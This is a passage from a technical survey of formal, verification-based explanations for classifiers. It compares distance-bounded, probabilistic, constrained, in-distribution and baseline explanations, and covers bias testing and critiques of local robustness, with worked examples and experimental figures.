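The paper illustrates this with a network that has three inputs and predicts class 2. With only feature 3 held fixed, merging three hidden neurons gives a range of 4 to 28 for class 1 and 17 to 59 for class 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't show whether {3} is sufficient. Merging only two of the neurons gives 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which don't overlap, so {3} is sufficient.

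The method returns the same explanation as deletion with the same order, but faster. On average, it took 41% less time on MNIST, 36% less on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and 56% less on GTSRB. Each GTSRB explanation still took an average of 10,235 seconds, or almost three hours.

The advantage is clearer when the total time is limited. After 100 seconds on MNIST, the sets averaged 204.4 pixels with the method and 408.7 without it. Features that the program hasn't reached when time runs out stay in the set, so an overall time limit makes explanations larger, just as a limit on each query does. The method doesn't help with a poor order, because it follows whatever order it is given.

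### Freeing many features at once

*FAME* tries to avoid the traversal order by freeing whole groups of features. It can't test features separately and free all those that pass, because features that are safe to free individually may not be safe to free together. In the four-weight example at radius 1, either feature 1 or feature 2 can safely be freed, but freeing both allows the prediction to change. Several features can safely be fixed at once, however. Those that each have an adversarial example in combination with the features already free must all stay fixed.

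To free a group of features safely, *FAME* uses bound propagation to obtain a linear upper bound on each rival class's lead over the predicted class. As with the linear classifiers above, each rival has a margin, and each freed feature uses up some of it. If the total stays within the margin for every rival, the whole group can be freed.

With one rival, sorting the features by this amount gives the largest possible group, as in an additive model. With several rivals, a feature may use little of one margin and a lot of another, and choosing the largest group becomes NP-hard. *FAME* therefore uses a greedy rule. For each feature, it calculates the largest share of any margin that the feature would use, then frees the features with the smallest shares first.

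In the paper's example, the margins over two rivals are 10 and 20. The first feature uses 2 and 8 of these margins, the second uses 7 and 4, and the third uses 3 and 3, so their largest shares are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3. The program frees the third feature and then the first. The second stays fixed because freeing it would bring the total for the first rival to 12, above the margin of 10. In single-round tests, the greedy rule came within nine features of the best possible group on average and was roughly 9 to 12 times faster than an exact solver.

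The linear limits are loose when all the features can change, so few features pass at first. *FAME* tightens them by assuming only a certain number of features may change at once. It frees a group, recalculates the limits and repeats until it can free no more groups, then tests the remaining features individually. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, repeating the procedure reduced the average explanation from 190 pixels to 122.

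Because bound propagation is incomplete, the result may still contain unnecessary features. An optional second stage uses attacks to find features that must stay and then runs VeriX+ on the rest. The table shows average explanation sizes and times for the four networks tested, where "FC" means fully connected and "CNN" means convolutional.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | *FAME*, first stage | *FAME*, both stages |
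|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280.2 (13.9 s) | 225.1 (8.8 s) | 224.4 (13.7 s) |
| MNIST-CNN | 159.8 (56.7 s) | 122.1 (5.6 s) | 113.5 (33.8 s) |
| GTSRB-FC | 313.4 (56.2 s) | 332.7 (5.3 s) | 332.7 (9.3 s) |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338.3 (185.0 s) | 322.4 (7.4 s) | 322.4 (138.1 s) |

The paper says that *FAME* consistently gives smaller explanations than VeriX+, but FAME's explanations are larger on GTSRB-FC. Both programs' final sets are subset-minimal, but such sets can differ in size. On the other three networks, FAME's first stage alone gives smaller sets than VeriX+ in less time.

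*FAME* also measures how far the first-stage result is from a minimal explanation, defined as the number of features in that result that the closest minimal explanation doesn't contain. It reports averages of 44 for MNIST-FC and 104 for MNIST-CNN. These figures seem to count the features still unresolved after the attacks, which would make them worst cases. On average, the second stage removed fewer than one feature from the MNIST-FC explanations and about nine from the MNIST-CNN ones. Where the second stage is too slow to run, the worst case is the only figure available, and it can be far too high.

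### How large the networks can be

With a complete verifier, running time rises quickly with network size. At a radius of 3% on MNIST, VeriX took an average of 161 seconds per explanation for a network with two hidden layers of ten units each, and 83 minutes for a small convolutional network.

Incomplete verifiers can handle networks that are too complex for exact methods. The most complex network in the *FAME* experiments is ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 classifier with two residual blocks, in which some connections skip layers. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. At a radius of 2/255, a single round of *FAME* freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, but repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. The paper reports an average of only 241 for the full procedure, which adds final steps that can only free more pixels. It doesn't explain the lower number, though the two averages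 may cover different images. These averages imply explanations of about 550 to 780 pixels, and nobody knows how many of those are necessary.

Wu and colleagues ran VeriX with an incomplete verifier on a traffic sign network with 106,416 ReLUs, compared with a few thousand in ResNet-2B. Each image took almost two and a half hours, and they don't report the average size of the explanations. A program that kept every pixel would return a sufficient set for a network of any size, so the number of ReLUs means little without the number of features the program freed.

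## Weakening the guarantee in other ways

Besides bounding the distance, we can avoid trivial explanations by allowing counterexamples as long as they are rare, ignoring inputs that never occur, or trying a single reference value for each left-out feature instead of all its values. Each option gives a different guarantee, and the algorithms that work for bounded explanations don't work for some of them.

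### Accepting rare counterexamples

A probabilistic explanation requires the prediction to hold for most completions, which are the ways of filling in the left-out features. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, introduce the idea for yes/no features. A set X is δ-relevant if:

> Pr(κ(x) = c, given that xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X) ≥ δ.

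Here δ is a required probability, not a tolerance on a numerical output. Wäldchen and colleagues sample the values of the free features uniformly and independently, so the probability is the share of completions that keep the class. Setting δ to 1 gives the original definition of a sufficient set.

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) extends the definition to more than two classes and to features with more than two values. Its example is a decision tree with three features. The first two have four possible values each and the third has two, so there are 32 possible inputs. The paper gives the shares for four of the eight sets at the instance (4, 4, 2), and the other four can be computed from its description of the tree.

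| Features held | Completions | Same class | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32 | 21 | 65.6% |
| {1} | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
| {2} | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
| {3} | 16 | 15 | 93.75% |
| {1, 2} | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| {1, 3} | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| {2, 3} | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The worst-case explanations are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. With feature 3 held fixed, only one of the 16 completions changes the class, but that one is enough to make a second feature necessary. If we require only 93% of the completions to keep the class, {3} is an explanation by itself. At 95%, the explanation needs two features again.

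Explanations can shrink more when many small effects add up. For the linear classifier with 100 equally influential features, every worst-case explanation has 75 features. If each free feature lowers the score by a random amount between zero and its maximum, instead of always by the maximum, an explanation needs only about 56 features to keep the class with 95% probability.

A probabilistic guarantee doesn't shorten explanations for parity. If even one bit is free, exactly half of the completions change the output, so any threshold above 50% still requires fixing every feature.

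The rare counterexamples may also be the ones that matter. Suppose applicants to a bank come from 50 countries, and its classifier refuses everyone from one of them but otherwise ignores where applicants live. If an explanation leaves out an approved applicant's country, 98% of completions are still approved. An explanation with a threshold of 95% can therefore omit the country, and an auditor relying on it would miss the discrimination.

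The probability also depends on how we draw the completions. Uniform, independent draws give a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of work experience the same weight as any other applicant. For images, they produce mostly noise, and a network's behaviour on noise may be weak evidence of its behaviour on photographs.

### Why adding a feature can lower the probability

In the table, holding feature 1 lowers the share of completions that keep the class from 65.6% to 62.5%, and holding feature 2 as well lowers it to 50%. Holding both features rules out 12 of the 21 completions that keep the class. These 12 have a different value for feature 1 or feature 2 and reach the class through another branch of the tree.

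Narrowing a collection of inputs can't break a worst-case guarantee, which is monotone. But it can remove more inputs that keep the class than inputs that change it, so the share that keeps the class can fall. Probabilistic explanations therefore lack monotonicity, which the deletion algorithm needs to find a minimal set in one pass.

A function that Wäldchen and colleagues use to illustrate neural networks shows the problem. It returns 1 when (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ ¬x₃ is true. At the instance (1, 1, 1), suppose we require a share of 60% and try the features in order:

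1. Freeing feature 1 leaves {2, 3}, with a share of 50%, so we keep it.
2. Freeing feature 2 leaves {1, 3}, also with 50%, so we keep it too.
3. Freeing feature 3 leaves {1, 2}, with 100%, so we free it.

Deletion returns {1, 2}, although {1}, {2} and the empty set also meet the threshold, with shares of 75%, 75% and 62.5%. Features 1 and 2 seemed necessary only because deletion tested them while feature 3 was still held fixed.

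*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* calls a set locally minimal if removing any single feature takes it below the threshold. The paper presents one pass of deletion as a way to find such a set, but in this example one pass returns {1, 2}, which isn't locally minimal. Repeating the pass until nothing changes guarantees local minimality.

Even a locally minimal set may be much larger than necessary. Suppose a classifier has two features with ten values each, and returns class 1 if both features equal 1 or neither does. At the instance (1, 1), the share of inputs in class 1 is 100% if we hold both features, 10% if we hold only one, and 82% if we hold none. With a threshold of 80%, repeated deletion can't remove either feature, so it returns the trivial explanation even though the empty set qualifies. The one-feature test for triviality fails here for the same reason.

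Such cases seem uncommon in practice. The paper reports that most of the locally minimal sets in its experiments were also subset-minimal. It also suggests starting deletion from an abductive explanation instead of the full input, so the result is never larger than that explanation.

Averaging over all inputs restores monotonicity. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz study sets of features that preserve a random input's class with a given average probability when held at their values in that input. Greedy deletion finds a subset-minimal set of this kind. If the distribution comes from a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. However, the resulting set describes the classifier as a whole and doesn't explain any particular decision.

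### Computing the probability

For a decision tree, checking one set of features is easy. Each input reaches exactly one leaf, so a program can count the completions that reach each leaf by multiplying the number of allowed values for each feature, then add up the counts for the leaves with the original class. But Bassan, Huang and Katz note that finding a subset-minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard even for decision trees. Finding a worst-case explanation for a tree takes only polynomial time.

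For general Boolean classifiers, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for any δ with 1/2 ≤ δ < 1. The NP part comes from choosing the set, and the PP part comes from comparing the share of completions with the threshold δ, which is hard when the two are very close.

Sampling avoids the second difficulty if we accept either answer when the share is between δ − γ and δ, for some gap γ. About 26,500 random completions are enough to estimate a share to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of features. If deletion makes 784 such queries and we want 99% confidence in all of them together, each query needs about 60,000 completions. The program only has to run the network on each completion, so it doesn't need a verifier.

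Finding a small set remains hard even with the gap. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set at most d^(1−α) times the size of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any fixed positive number. This is a very weak requirement, since the set of all features is at most d times the size of any non-empty set.

### Testing Anchors against a worst-case guarantee

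Anchors is a widely used method that gives probabilistic explanations without a proof. It samples changed inputs and looks for a set of features with high precision, meaning that the prediction rarely changes while those features stay fixed. Two groups tested these explanations, called anchors, under stricter conditions.

La Malfa and colleagues checked whether a verifier could find an adversarial example inside the boxes around each left-out word's nearest neighbours. They used film reviews from the SST dataset and Twitter messages, with 15 neighbours per word for fully connected networks and 25 for convolutional ones.

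| Network and dataset | Average precision | Robust within the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| fully connected, SST | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| fully connected, Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| convolutional, SST | 0.995 | 0% |
| convolutional, Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

Anchors estimated precision by replacing words with alternatives from a language model. La Malfa and colleagues considered the boxes small compared with the range of those replacements, so they had expected precise anchors to be fairly robust. They also point out that Anchors was never designed to provide this kind of guarantee.

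However, the test replaces an average with a worst case and also replaces actual words with boxes that include vectors matching no word. Some of the failures may occur only at such vectors, so 12.5% may understate the share of anchors that would hold under every real replacement from the same neighbourhoods. The sample was also small. La Malfa and colleagues describe choosing 40 texts, and 12.5% of 40 is five.

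Wu and colleagues used real images instead. They computed anchors for 100 MNIST digits and 100 GTSRB traffic signs, kept the pixels in each anchor, and replaced the rest with pixels from other images in the same dataset. An anchor failed if any of the resulting images changed the prediction.

| Overlays per image | MNIST anchors that survived | GTSRB anchors that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
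| 100 | 52 of 100 | 23 of 100 |
| 500 | 40 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| 1,000 | 37 of 100 | 15 of 100 |

In one case, replacing the background of a "keep right" sign made the network classify it as "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

An anchor can have high precision and still fail once in 1,000 overlays. With a precision of 0.999, it would have only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 independent overlays without failing. But the early failures suggest that some anchors were much less reliable. If all the MNIST anchors had the same failure rate, a 15% loss after ten overlays would grow to about 80% after 100, but the actual loss was 48%. The anchors' failure rates must therefore have differed widely, with some anchors failing often and others rarely or never.

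The anchors weren't especially short either, averaging 495 pixels on MNIST and 558 on GTSRB. VeriX's explanations were shorter on both datasets, and Wu and colleagues list them as 100% robust. But that figure covers small changes to each pixel, not overlays, so a VeriX explanation could fail the overlay test too.

A verifier can also repair an anchor. La Malfa and colleagues keep the anchor's words and search for the fewest additional words that make the explanation robust. The user can then see how much the original explanation was missing.

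### Excluding impossible inputs

Many counterexamples to an unbounded guarantee are inputs that can't exist. We can instead require the prediction to hold only for inputs that satisfy a set of constraints on the features. These inputs form a perturbation set, so monotonicity and duality still hold, and deletion still gives a subset-minimal explanation.

Gorji and Rubin (2021) prove in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* that every unconstrained explanation contains an explanation under the constraints. Their example is a company that shortlists graduates based on which of four courses they took: logic, probability, artificial intelligence and knowledge representation. For a graduate who took all four, the unconstrained explanations are {logic, knowledge representation} and {probability, knowledge representation}.

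However, the university requires probability for AI, and either AI or logic for knowledge representation. Everyone who took knowledge representation has therefore also taken logic or probability, so {knowledge representation} is enough.

Constraints can also make a trivial explanation short. For example, the bank approves only applicants who meet all ten of its requirements. If any applicant who meets the first requirement must also meet the other nine, the first alone explains an approval.

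Existing programs can compute these explanations after a small change to the classifier. Gorji and Rubin change it to return the original class for every impossible input, which removes those inputs as counterexamples. Giving impossible inputs a different class would make each of them a counterexample, and the explanations would become as long as possible.

If the constraints are correct, the guarantee still covers every input that can occur, except those that break the constraints because of a data-entry error or deliberate manipulation.

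*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2023) shows that constraints can also produce misleading explanations, which may name a feature the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier approves a drug for anyone who isn't pregnant, and the constraints state that only women can be pregnant. For a male patient, both {not pregnant} and {male} are explanations, although the classifier never uses sex. An auditor who sees only {male} could wrongly conclude that the classifier uses sex.

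There can also be very many such explanations. Suppose a classifier returns the value of feature 20, and a constraint says that feature 20 is 1 exactly when at least ten of the other 19 features are 1. If all the features are 1, any ten of those 19 form an explanation. That gives 92,378 explanations in addition to {20}, the only one that reflects how the classifier works.

Cooper and Amgoud's solution is to discard an explanation if another covers all the same possible inputs and more. {Not pregnant} covers all men and some women, so it replaces {male}. This makes the problem harder, because the program also has to rule out every alternative with wider coverage.

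Preferring wider coverage doesn't always decide between two explanations. Suppose twelve yes/no features encode the month, and exactly one of them must be "yes". A decision that depends on the month being March then has two explanations. One is {March}, and the other is the eleven remaining month features, all "no". Both cover the same inputs, so we need an explicit rule to prefer the shorter one.

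### Excluding implausible inputs

Some inputs are possible but so unusual that we may not want to guard against them. In-distribution explanations cover only inputs that resemble the data. It is difficult to decide which inputs count as similar enough, because a formal guarantee needs an exact boundary.

The simplest choice is to consider only the inputs in a dataset. A set of features is sufficient if every recorded input with the same values on those features has the same class. Checking this takes one pass through the data, but the result can be meaningless when few inputs share those values. If only one customer in the dataset earns exactly 41,250 euros, {income} is sufficient for her approval simply because no other customer has the same income. Grouping incomes into ranges helps, but the explanation then depends on how the ranges are chosen.

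Cooper and Amgoud find that computing explanations under constraints takes much less computation when working from a sample, but that the explanations of different decisions are then no longer guaranteed to be coherent with each other. For example, if a sample contains no customer with both a high income and a missed payment, {high income} could explain approvals and {missed payment} could explain refusals, although a future customer may have both.

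We could instead train a second model to score how plausible an input is and require the prediction to hold for every input that scores above a threshold. This covers inputs outside the dataset, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the second model is, and a verifier has to handle both models at once.

### Replacing left-out features with a baseline

A baseline explanation uses a single reference input z. A set X of features is sufficient relative to z if the classifier still returns class c when the features in X keep their values from v and the others take theirs from z. Checking a set takes one run of the classifier. According to Bassan, Eliav and Gur, finding a smallest baseline explanation of a neural network is NP-complete, which is hard but easier than finding a smallest worst-case or probabilistic one.

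The guarantee covers only one changed input, so the choice of baseline is crucial. Some models have a natural baseline. Many language models, for example, are trained to handle a special symbol that hides a word, and Bassan, Eliav and Gur suggest replacing the left-out words with it.

For images, people often use a black baseline. Replacing a pixel that is already black changes nothing, so a minimal explanation with this baseline never includes a black pixel. On handwritten digits, this hides much of what the network uses. For instance, VeriX's explanation of a "1" includes background pixels that must stay dark to rule out an "8", a "5" or a "2".

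A baseline can also make the explanation empty. If a bank uses its average applicant as the baseline and the classifier approves that applicant, the empty set is a sufficient explanation for every approval.

Baseline explanations aren't monotone either. Consider a classifier that returns class 1 when both features equal 1 or neither does, and class 0 otherwise. For the instance (1, 1) and the baseline (2, 2), the empty set is sufficient because (2, 2) is in class 1, but {1} isn't, because (1, 2) is in class 0. The concept-based method of Canizales and colleagues assumes this never happens when it erases all the other concepts at once.

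For some classifiers, though, a baseline gives the full unbounded guarantee. Under the loan rule, having collateral, a steady income or a clean record never hurts an applicant. The worst completion therefore sets every left-out feature to "no", and if the bank still approves, it approves for every other completion. The same works for any classifier in which each feature has a known worst value that doesn't depend on the other features.

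### Stating ranges instead of exact values

An ordinary explanation holds each included feature at its exact value, such as an income of 41,250 euros. An inflated explanation widens these values into ranges as far as possible while the guarantee still holds, such as an income of at least 30,000 euros. A most general explanation uses the ranges that together cover as much of the feature space as possible.

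Ranges make an explanation more informative but don't prevent it from being trivial. A rule with ranges still has to restrict every necessary feature, because if it left one unrestricted, it would cover an input that differs only in that feature and has another class. For a parity classifier, we can't widen any value, so the rule covers only the original input.

For the toy classifier of Huang and Marques-Silva (class 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃), the unbounded explanation at (1, 1, 1) repeats the three values. If we allow ranges instead of exact values, we can guarantee class 1 whenever 1 ≤ x₁ < 2, x₂ ≤ 2 and x₃ ≤ 2. This rule still constrains every feature, but it covers infinitely many inputs instead of one.

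The ranges aren't unique. We could instead let x₁ go down to 0.5, but x₂ and x₃ would then have to stay at or below 1. If a program widens one feature at a time, the ranges it finds depend on the order of the features, much as the result of deletion does, and each range requires additional verifier queries.

### Choosing between the options

| Option | What it still guarantees | How it can fail | Cost of checking one set |
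|---|---|---|---|
| distance bound | same class for every change within the radius | larger changes may alter the class | one verifier query |
| probabilistic | same class for a stated share of completions | the exceptions may matter most, and the share depends on the distribution | counting for decision trees, sampling for networks |
| domain constraints | same class for every possible input with the listed values | it may name features that the classifier ignores | one verifier query that includes the constraints |
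| in-distribution | same class for every input that counts as plausible | sparse data makes almost any set look sufficient | one pass through the data, or a query that includes a second model |
| baseline | same class for one changed input | other values may alter the class | one run of the classifier |
| ranges | same class throughout the ranges, whatever the left-out features do | necessary features all remain | one verifier query, plus more to widen the ranges |

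If reliable domain constraints are available, they are the best place to start, because they remove only counterexamples that can't occur. We can combine them with any of the other options. If the explanation is meant to show which features the classifier uses, it should also pass Cooper and Amgoud's coverage test.

A probabilistic explanation is suitable when the left-out features vary randomly, an occasional error is acceptable, and we have a realistic distribution to sample from. It is a poor choice for safety-critical systems, for detecting discrimination, or when someone might deliberately search for a counterexample. In those cases, a distance bound is better if it covers the relevant changes, because even a rare counterexample within the bound invalidates the explanation.

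In-distribution explanations work best when each feature has few possible values and the dataset contains many examples of each relevant combination. Baselines are useful for quick screening, or when we can prove that the baseline is the worst case. Ranges are worth adding when the explanation has few features but their exact values tell the reader little, or when every feature is necessary and the reader wants to know how much each one matters.

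## Reading and reporting a bounded explanation

A bounded explanation guarantees only that the prediction stays the same if the input stays within the perturbation set and the listed features keep their values. For the linear classifier with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a margin of 5, the explanation {1, 2} at an l∞ radius of 1.5 means that features 3 and 4 can each move by up to 1.5, in any combination, without changing the class.

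### What the explanation does not show

A classifier may still use features that the explanation leaves out. Wu and colleagues call these features "irrelevant", which can mislead readers because their definition only covers changes of up to ε made while the listed features stay fixed. In the four-weight example, {1, 2} is sufficient up to a radius of 1.667, so at 1.7 features 3 and 4 together can change the class. Even within the radius of 1.5, feature 4 can matter if feature 2 also changes. Lowering feature 2 by 1.5 reduces the score by 4.5 points and leaves the class unchanged, but lowering feature 4 by 1.5 as well reduces the score by 6 points in total and changes the class.

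An empty explanation shows only that the class doesn't change within the chosen radius of the input. The classifier may still use the features. For one image of a handwritten zero, Wu and colleagues report that all the pixels become irrelevant at a radius of 1%, although pixels are the network's only input. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, give a smaller example with two features. At the instance (0, 1), the explanation is empty at radius 0.5 and {1} at radius 0.7, because the class changes once x₁ reaches about 0.695. The classifier uses x₁ in the same way in both cases.

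A decision can also have explanations other than the one reported. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) describes an admissions classifier that admits an applicant called Robin. The decision has five unbounded explanations, three of which include Robin's rich hometown. Someone who sees only one explanation might think the hometown was essential or that it played no role, depending on which one they see. *FAME* treats the most concise explanations as the most useful, but someone who sees only the shortest still doesn't know what the others contain.

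Listing all the explanations is often impractical, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of features. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) describes an alternative called the complete reason, a single formula whose prime implicants are exactly the explanations of the decision. A program can compute this formula in linear time if the classifier is already in a suitable logical form, but neural networks usually aren't.

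A sufficient set guarantees the prediction even if the prediction is wrong. One network tested by La Malfa and colleagues wrongly classified the review "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative. The explanation was still valid, and its reliance on "not" helped them see that the network had missed the double negation.

### Testing a decision for bias

These distinctions matter in bias detection. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender, would change the decision. In *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems*, Liu and Lorini (2021) give the example of Alice, whose application is rejected but would have been accepted if she were a man. They show that a decision is biased exactly when some contrastive explanation consists only of protected features, as {gender} does in Alice's case.

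La Malfa and colleagues adapt the definition to a perturbation set. In the notation used here, a decision is biased relative to P(v) if:

> some x in P(v) has xᵢ = vᵢ for every unprotected feature i, and κ(x) ≠ c.

They prove that this holds exactly when no sufficient set avoids the protected features. To see why, suppose we fix all the unprotected features and let only the protected ones change. If no adversarial example exists, the unprotected features form a sufficient set. If one exists, the unprotected features are not sufficient, and by monotonicity neither is any subset of them.

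La Malfa and colleagues apply this result by searching for an explanation without the protected words. But the proof shows that a single verifier query, with only the protected features free, is enough to determine whether the decision is biased. If the decision is unbiased, an explanation can still show which unprotected features are enough to guarantee it.

*Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity* (2026) applies the unbounded test to a model that predicts whether people working in technology will seek mental health treatment, with gender as the protected feature. The model predicts that one person won't seek treatment, and every explanation of that prediction includes gender, so the decision is biased. The test therefore identifies particular people affected by the bias, which an average over the whole dataset would not.

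A decision is biased only if every explanation of it includes a protected feature. Robin's decision is unbiased because two of its five explanations leave out hometown. But Darwiche and Hirth prove that a classifier makes at least one biased decision, possibly about someone else, exactly when a protected feature appears in some explanation of some decision. Robin's other three explanations include hometown, so the classifier is biased.

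We infer from the definitions that one direction of this result also holds for bounded explanations, provided that the perturbation set, such as a ball or a box, still contains a changed input after we restore one of its features to its original value. Suppose feature 1 of the four-weight classifier is protected. At an l∞ radius of 1.1, the explanations are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3, 4}. The last one does not contain feature 1, so this decision is unbiased at that radius. But {1, 2} contains feature 1, so another applicant is treated differently because of it. Lowering features 3 and 4 by 1.1 each gives an applicant who is approved with a margin of 1.7. Lowering her feature 1 by 1.1 would reduce the margin by 4.4 and lead to a refusal.

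A protected feature in a bounded explanation is therefore evidence of a biased classifier if a real adversarial example shows that the feature had to stay, but not if it was kept only because of a timeout. An explanation without protected features doesn't show that the classifier is unbiased, because the biased decisions may concern people outside the perturbation set.

### How the perturbation set changes the verdict

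The four-weight decision is unbiased with respect to feature 1 at radius 1.1 but biased at 1.5, where both explanations, {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, contain feature 1. It becomes biased at 1.25, where changing feature 1 alone becomes enough to alter the class. Enlarging the perturbation set can make an unbiased decision biased but never the reverse, because the larger set still contains the adversarial example that proves the bias.

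The same applies to the two film reviews for which La Malfa and colleagues found a biased decision, a review of *Austin Powers in Goldmember* at k = 27 and a review of *Frida* at k = 375. Both decisions come from a network that reads ten words and is 80% accurate, and the protected words are proper names. La Malfa and colleagues don't report the verdict for either review at any other k.

Each word counts as its own nearest neighbour, so at k = 1 the box contains only the original word and no decision can be biased. As k grows, each box contains the previous one. Each verdict must therefore switch once from unbiased to biased, at some k from 2 to 27 for the first review and from 2 to 375 for the second. Most people would probably not consider the network biased against those names if the second verdict switches only at 300, but they might if it switches at 5. Reporting the smallest k at which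 the verdict changes would be more informative than reporting one k at which the decision is biased.

La Malfa and colleagues also give an example that uses balls of radius 0.05 instead of boxes. The text is "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", and every sufficient set includes "Derrida". This result is hard to compare with the other two.

### Who chooses the radius

A bank can pass a bias test by choosing a radius small enough to keep "postcode" out of its explanations. Unless the input lies exactly on the decision boundary, a small enough radius gives an empty explanation, which contains no protected features. A company that wants to pass the test therefore has an incentive to choose a small radius. This objection is an inference from the definitions, not a published finding. Wu and colleagues present the choice of the radius, ε, as an advantage, since users can see how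 the explanation varies with it and pick a value that suits their application. Huang and Marques-Silva similarly let the radius depend on the intended coverage of the explanation or the desired degree of robustness. Neither paper requires the person who chooses the radius to be independent of the person whose model is under review.

The problem is worst for features with only a few possible values. Izza and Marques-Silva point out that if features are categorical and the l₀ limit is below 1, no feature can change. Similarly, if a feature is coded as 0 or 1, it can't switch within an l∞ radius of 0.1. Every decision then passes a bias test for that feature, even if the classifier uses only that feature.

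Wu and colleagues motivate their method with a model that diagnoses skin diseases. An explanation might list only a patient's lesions, even though patients with similar lesions but a different skin tone get a different diagnosis. Wu and colleagues suggest that their method could reveal such bias by including skin tone in the explanation. But it can only do so if the perturbation set allows a change from one skin tone category to another. With three categories coded as 0, 0.5 and 1, a radius of 5% is too small to allow this change and would hide the bias.

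The main argument against removing the bound is that a model may then fail a check because of inputs that never occur. Wu and colleagues consider it neither necessary nor realistic to allow every possible input. The linear model could refuse an applicant only if her work experience changed by 5,000 years. If the model used age instead, her decision would count as biased under an unbounded test. For text, such a test could flag nearly every review that contains a name, and a test that nearly every model fails can't separate good models from bad ones.

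This argument justifies excluding impossible values, but not an arbitrary small radius. For a bias test, the natural perturbation set lets each protected feature take every value that real people have, such as any age from 18 to 100. The unprotected features stay fixed, so their radius doesn't matter. If three protected features have two, six and ten possible values, we only need to run the classifier on the 119 other combinations. For names in a review, we could try every name on a long list, which would also produce an actual text as evidence. We only need a numerical radius when there is no such list, and then the report should state the radius at which the verdict changes.

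### The criticism of local robustness

Izza and Marques-Silva raise a more general objection to robustness claims. They define a classifier as globally robust if any two inputs within distance ε of each other have the same class. They prove that a classifier with real-valued features can satisfy this for some positive ε only if it assigns every input to the same class. Otherwise, the class must change at some point on a straight line between two inputs of different classes, and any ball around that point, however small, contains inputs from both classes.

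Their example is a classifier with one feature, trained on five points. It returns class 1 when x₁ is at least about 0.6946. The nearest training point is 0.7, so testing only the training points suggests that the classifier is robust up to a radius of about 0.0054, but at the threshold it isn't robust at any radius.

They also tested 13 binarised neural networks, a type with heavily simplified weights, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each network, a solver looked for two images that differed by the smallest possible amount but had different classes. It found a pair for every network, usually within a few seconds. Such a pair must exist for any classifier that uses more than one class, so the experiment mainly shows how quickly a solver can find one.

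Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that any classifier declared locally robust is guaranteed not to be, and that current efforts to deliver local robustness are misguided. They criticise VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, because it samples test points from existing datasets. Their proof shows that results at sampled points can't establish robustness everywhere, but it doesn't refute a claim about one input. If a verifier proves that no adversarial example exists within 0.005 of 0.7, that remains true even though the classifier isn't robust at 0.6946.

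They anticipate the reply that only inputs from a realistic distribution matter. Their answer is that researchers have to infer such a distribution from a tiny part of the feature space, and that it makes other inputs unlikely without ruling them out. Other researchers avoid the problem by requiring less than robustness at every point:

- The classifier can refuse to answer near the boundary. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) describes a definition under which no two nearby inputs may receive different classes, unless the classifier abstains on one of them.
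- *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires robustness only above a certain level of confidence, and looks for the lowest level at which it holds.
- *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) measures how likely a robustness requirement is to fail, instead of requiring it to hold everywhere.

These definitions answer the objection in practice, but they leave the proof intact.

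The objection also doesn't rule out bounded explanations, because each one makes a claim about a single input. Izza and Marques-Silva themselves recommend robustness tools for computing them. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), an overview of the field, describes bounded explanations as giving up global validity for a local definition that existing tools can handle.

The proof implies that some inputs have a non-empty explanation at every radius, however small, because they lie on the decision boundary. It also implies that a guarantee for one input doesn't transfer to its neighbours. In the one-feature example, the explanation at 0.7 is empty for a radius of 0.005. That guarantees class 1 at 0.696, but 0.696 is only about 0.0014 from the boundary, so its own explanation at the same radius contains the feature. A second applicant who closely resembles the first therefore needs a separate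 explanation. For the same reason, short explanations for 100 test images don't show that explanations are short in general.

### When to keep the unbounded guarantee

The unbounded guarantee is better when there are few features and their actual domains are small. Ten yes/no features give 1,024 possible inputs, so we can run the classifier on all of them, and a numerical radius would only add an arbitrary choice.

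An unbounded explanation is also better when a claim has to hold for every applicant. Under the loan rule, the unbounded explanation {collateral} means that the bank approves everyone who offers collateral. A bounded explanation would only cover applicants who resemble this one, which isn't enough if the bank wants to publish the rule or a regulator wants to enforce it. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) shows how to describe all of a classifier's biased decisions with a logical formula, instead of testing decisions one at a time. The method is for classifiers expressed in Boolean logic, so it suits small models with yes/no features better than image networks.

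A third case is when people can change their own data as much as they like. If the radius for income allows for honest mistakes of up to 600 euros, the guarantee doesn't cover an applicant who deliberately overstates their income by 20,000 euros.

### What to report

The explanation should come with enough information for someone else to check it and judge how much it means:

1. **Perturbation set.** State what counts as one feature and which values each left-out feature may take. For categorical features, state whether they can change at all.
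2. **Distance.** Name the norm and the scaling, and convert the radius into the original units, such as euros or grey levels.
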